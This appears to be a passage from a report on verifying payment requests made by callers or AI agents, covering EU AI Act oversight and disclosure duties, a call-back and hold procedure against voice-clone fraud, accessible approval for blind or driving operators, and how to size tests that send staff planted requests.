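A payment workflow could require the manager to enter the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the firm's file before the approval button becomes active. A mismatch with the requested account would then be hard to overlook. The software has to check the digits against the stored record, because copying them from the request would defeat the purpose. After a few hundred invoices, managers might do even this without much thought.

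Quicker checks don't necessarily lead to better judgements. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which a display that helped people find errors in agents' work faster also gave them false confidence. A firm that introduces such a display should measure which errors its staff catch as well as how confident they feel.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the postponement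 did not change the oversight obligations.

An agent that pays ordinary invoices does not obviously fall into any of the Annex III categories, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Many firms will therefore have to decide for themselves how closely a person should supervise such an agent.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists voice assistants, avatars and AI agents among the systems this covers. People must receive the information clearly, in an accessible form and no later than the first interaction.

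Article 50 of the EU AI Act places two duties on providers of AI systems and two on deployers, the organisations that use them, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. One of the deployers' duties concerns deepfakes, so a company that had an AI speak in its director's voice would have to consider it. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

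Requiring AI callers to identify themselves will not stop criminals, who will ignore the rule. When a caller does say "I'm an AI assistant", the operator still does not know whether the requested action is right. Hebbel-Seeger's podcast experiment suggests that the announcement might even make people less careful, so a firm should not count it as a safeguard.

### The €48,000 payment, step by step

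Late on a Friday, the purchasing director video-calls the finance manager to say that the supplier has changed banks and €48,000 has to be paid today.

1. The manager asks which delivery the invoice covers, notes the answer and explains that the firm does not accept new bank details during calls. The conversation ends without an approval.
2. The payment system shows the account on file next to the new one, along with the delivery record and all earlier payments for the same invoice. The manager enters the last four digits of the account on file.
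3. The manager phones the director on the number in the staff directory, then phones the supplier on the number in the original contract.
4. The system holds the payment until the next working day. Neither the director nor the manager can shorten the hold.
5. A colleague who was not on the call reviews the system's record and the supplier's confirmation.
6. The manager authorises the payment at the bank. The bank compares the supplier's name with the account number and ties the code to €48,000 and that account.

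If the caller used a voice clone, the real director will probably expose the fraud in step 3. If a genuine director misread the new account number, the supplier can correct it in the same step. If the firm has already paid the invoice, the record in step 2 should show this. If a criminal posing as the supplier has deceived the director, the director will confirm the request in good faith, but the real supplier will not.

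When a request would change a supplier's bank details, the phone call to the supplier provides most of the protection against fraud. If one such request in twenty is fraudulent and the earlier rates apply (the supplier confirms 98% of genuine requests and 2% of fraudulent ones), a confirmation lowers the chance of fraud from 5% to about 0.1%.

A director who secretly works with the supplier could pass all these checks, because both would confirm the request, the account would belong to the supplier and the paperwork would match. Only someone who knows the goods never arrived could object, so the delivery record should come from the warehouse, not the purchasing department.

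If the firm's AI agent makes the request, the manager does not need to phone the director to identify the agent. The payment system can show the exact instruction and where the new account number came from. If the number came from an email, the manager still has to phone the supplier. For a repeat payment to an account the firm has used for years, the manager could skip the phone calls and the second approver, and approval might take less than a minute.

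### Operators who need speech

Some operators cannot use a screen at all, and others cannot use one while working. The essential part of the approval screen is the exact record, which does not have to be visual.

A blind employee can read the record with a screen reader, which converts text to speech, or a braille display, which converts it to raised dots. Both let the employee go back, compare two fields and check an account number digit by digit. Unlike an agent's spoken summary, the screen reader's speech comes from the system's record, at a pace the employee controls. Developers should put the old and new account numbers next to each other in the reading order, because a listener cannot glance across a table.

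Accessible approval also requires accessible authentication. Under Article 88 of the agreed payment regulation, banks would have to offer every customer, including people with disabilities, a suitable and free way to authenticate. Banks could not require a smartphone unless the customer had agreed to a service available only through a mobile app.

Checking a record would take a driver's attention off the road, so the agent could save important requests until the car is parked, or send them to a colleague at a desk. While the car is moving, it could ask only about actions that are easy to undo, such as a change of route. A read-back helps with a text message the driver has just dictated, but not with a payment the agent proposes.

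Some requests cannot wait. A technician who is driving when a server fails may have to choose between approving a repair they have only heard described and leaving customers without service. For such cases, the firm can allow a spoken approval to trigger only a few reversible steps, such as switching to a backup server. Permanent changes would wait until someone had seen the record.

### Measuring the effect of the channel

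A firm can find out whether its staff check calls less carefully than emails by sending them harmless test requests. It writes a set of good and bad requests and randomly assigns each one to email, phone or video. It keeps the wording, amounts and claimed senders as similar as possible across channels. Payments for the bad requests go to an account the firm controls, or the payment system intercepts them. When an AI agent makes the request, the software must block the planted action even if the operator approves it.

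Test requests that should be approved matter as much as those that should be stopped. Real requests could be used to measure how often the workflow stops legitimate ones, but people may phone mainly when a payment is urgent or complicated, so the real calls and emails would not be comparable.

For each channel, the firm uses the refusals to calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). These measures help show whether staff who miss more requests they should refuse on the phone need better evidence or a stricter rule. The firm should also ask some staff afterwards what they privately thought, to find out who gave in under pressure. Asking before they decide would make them think more about the request and change the result.

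The number of tests depends on the difference the firm wants to detect. A common approximation for the number of bad requests in each channel is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and the factor 7.85 is for 80% power and 5% significance. The test would detect a true difference of p₁ − p₂ four times in five, and would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. The firm needs 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 bad requests per channel, to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, and about 290 to tell 80% from 70%.

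Small differences between the rates of rare events are much harder to detect. If a firm's failure rates matched the medians from Verizon's phishing simulations (2% and 1.4%), it would need about 7,300 tests per channel to confirm the difference, and only a very large company could run that many.

Diagnosing the cause can also take more tests than detecting a lower catch rate. Suppose a firm sends 80 good and 80 bad requests through each channel and gets the rates from the invented example. It could be fairly sure that listener B's d′ is between 0.6 and 1.8 lower than the reader's. For listener A, the difference in d′ could be anything from about −0.6 to 0.7. The firm would know that phone requests got through more often but could not rule out a moderate loss of sensitivity.

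The formula also assumes the results are independent. Eighty tests of one employee would reveal little about the others. If each employee judges eight bad requests in a single channel, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the number of tests needed rises from about 80 to about 135.

Frequent tests change the behaviour they measure. In a firm with 4,000 payment requests a year, 160 bad test requests would raise the share of bad requests to about 4%, from perhaps 0.1% normally. Staff would probably become more alert in every channel. The comparison between channels might still be fair, but the catch rates would overstate how many bad requests staff normally catch. Spreading the tests over several years would reduce the problem, though voice clones and staff would both change in the meantime.

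Finally, the firm should record what happens after a reviewer's first reaction. A manager may believe a fake director completely and still avoid the loss by calling back, but a test that records only whether the manager believed the caller would count this as a failure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and effort it takes, and whether they recover from mistakes.
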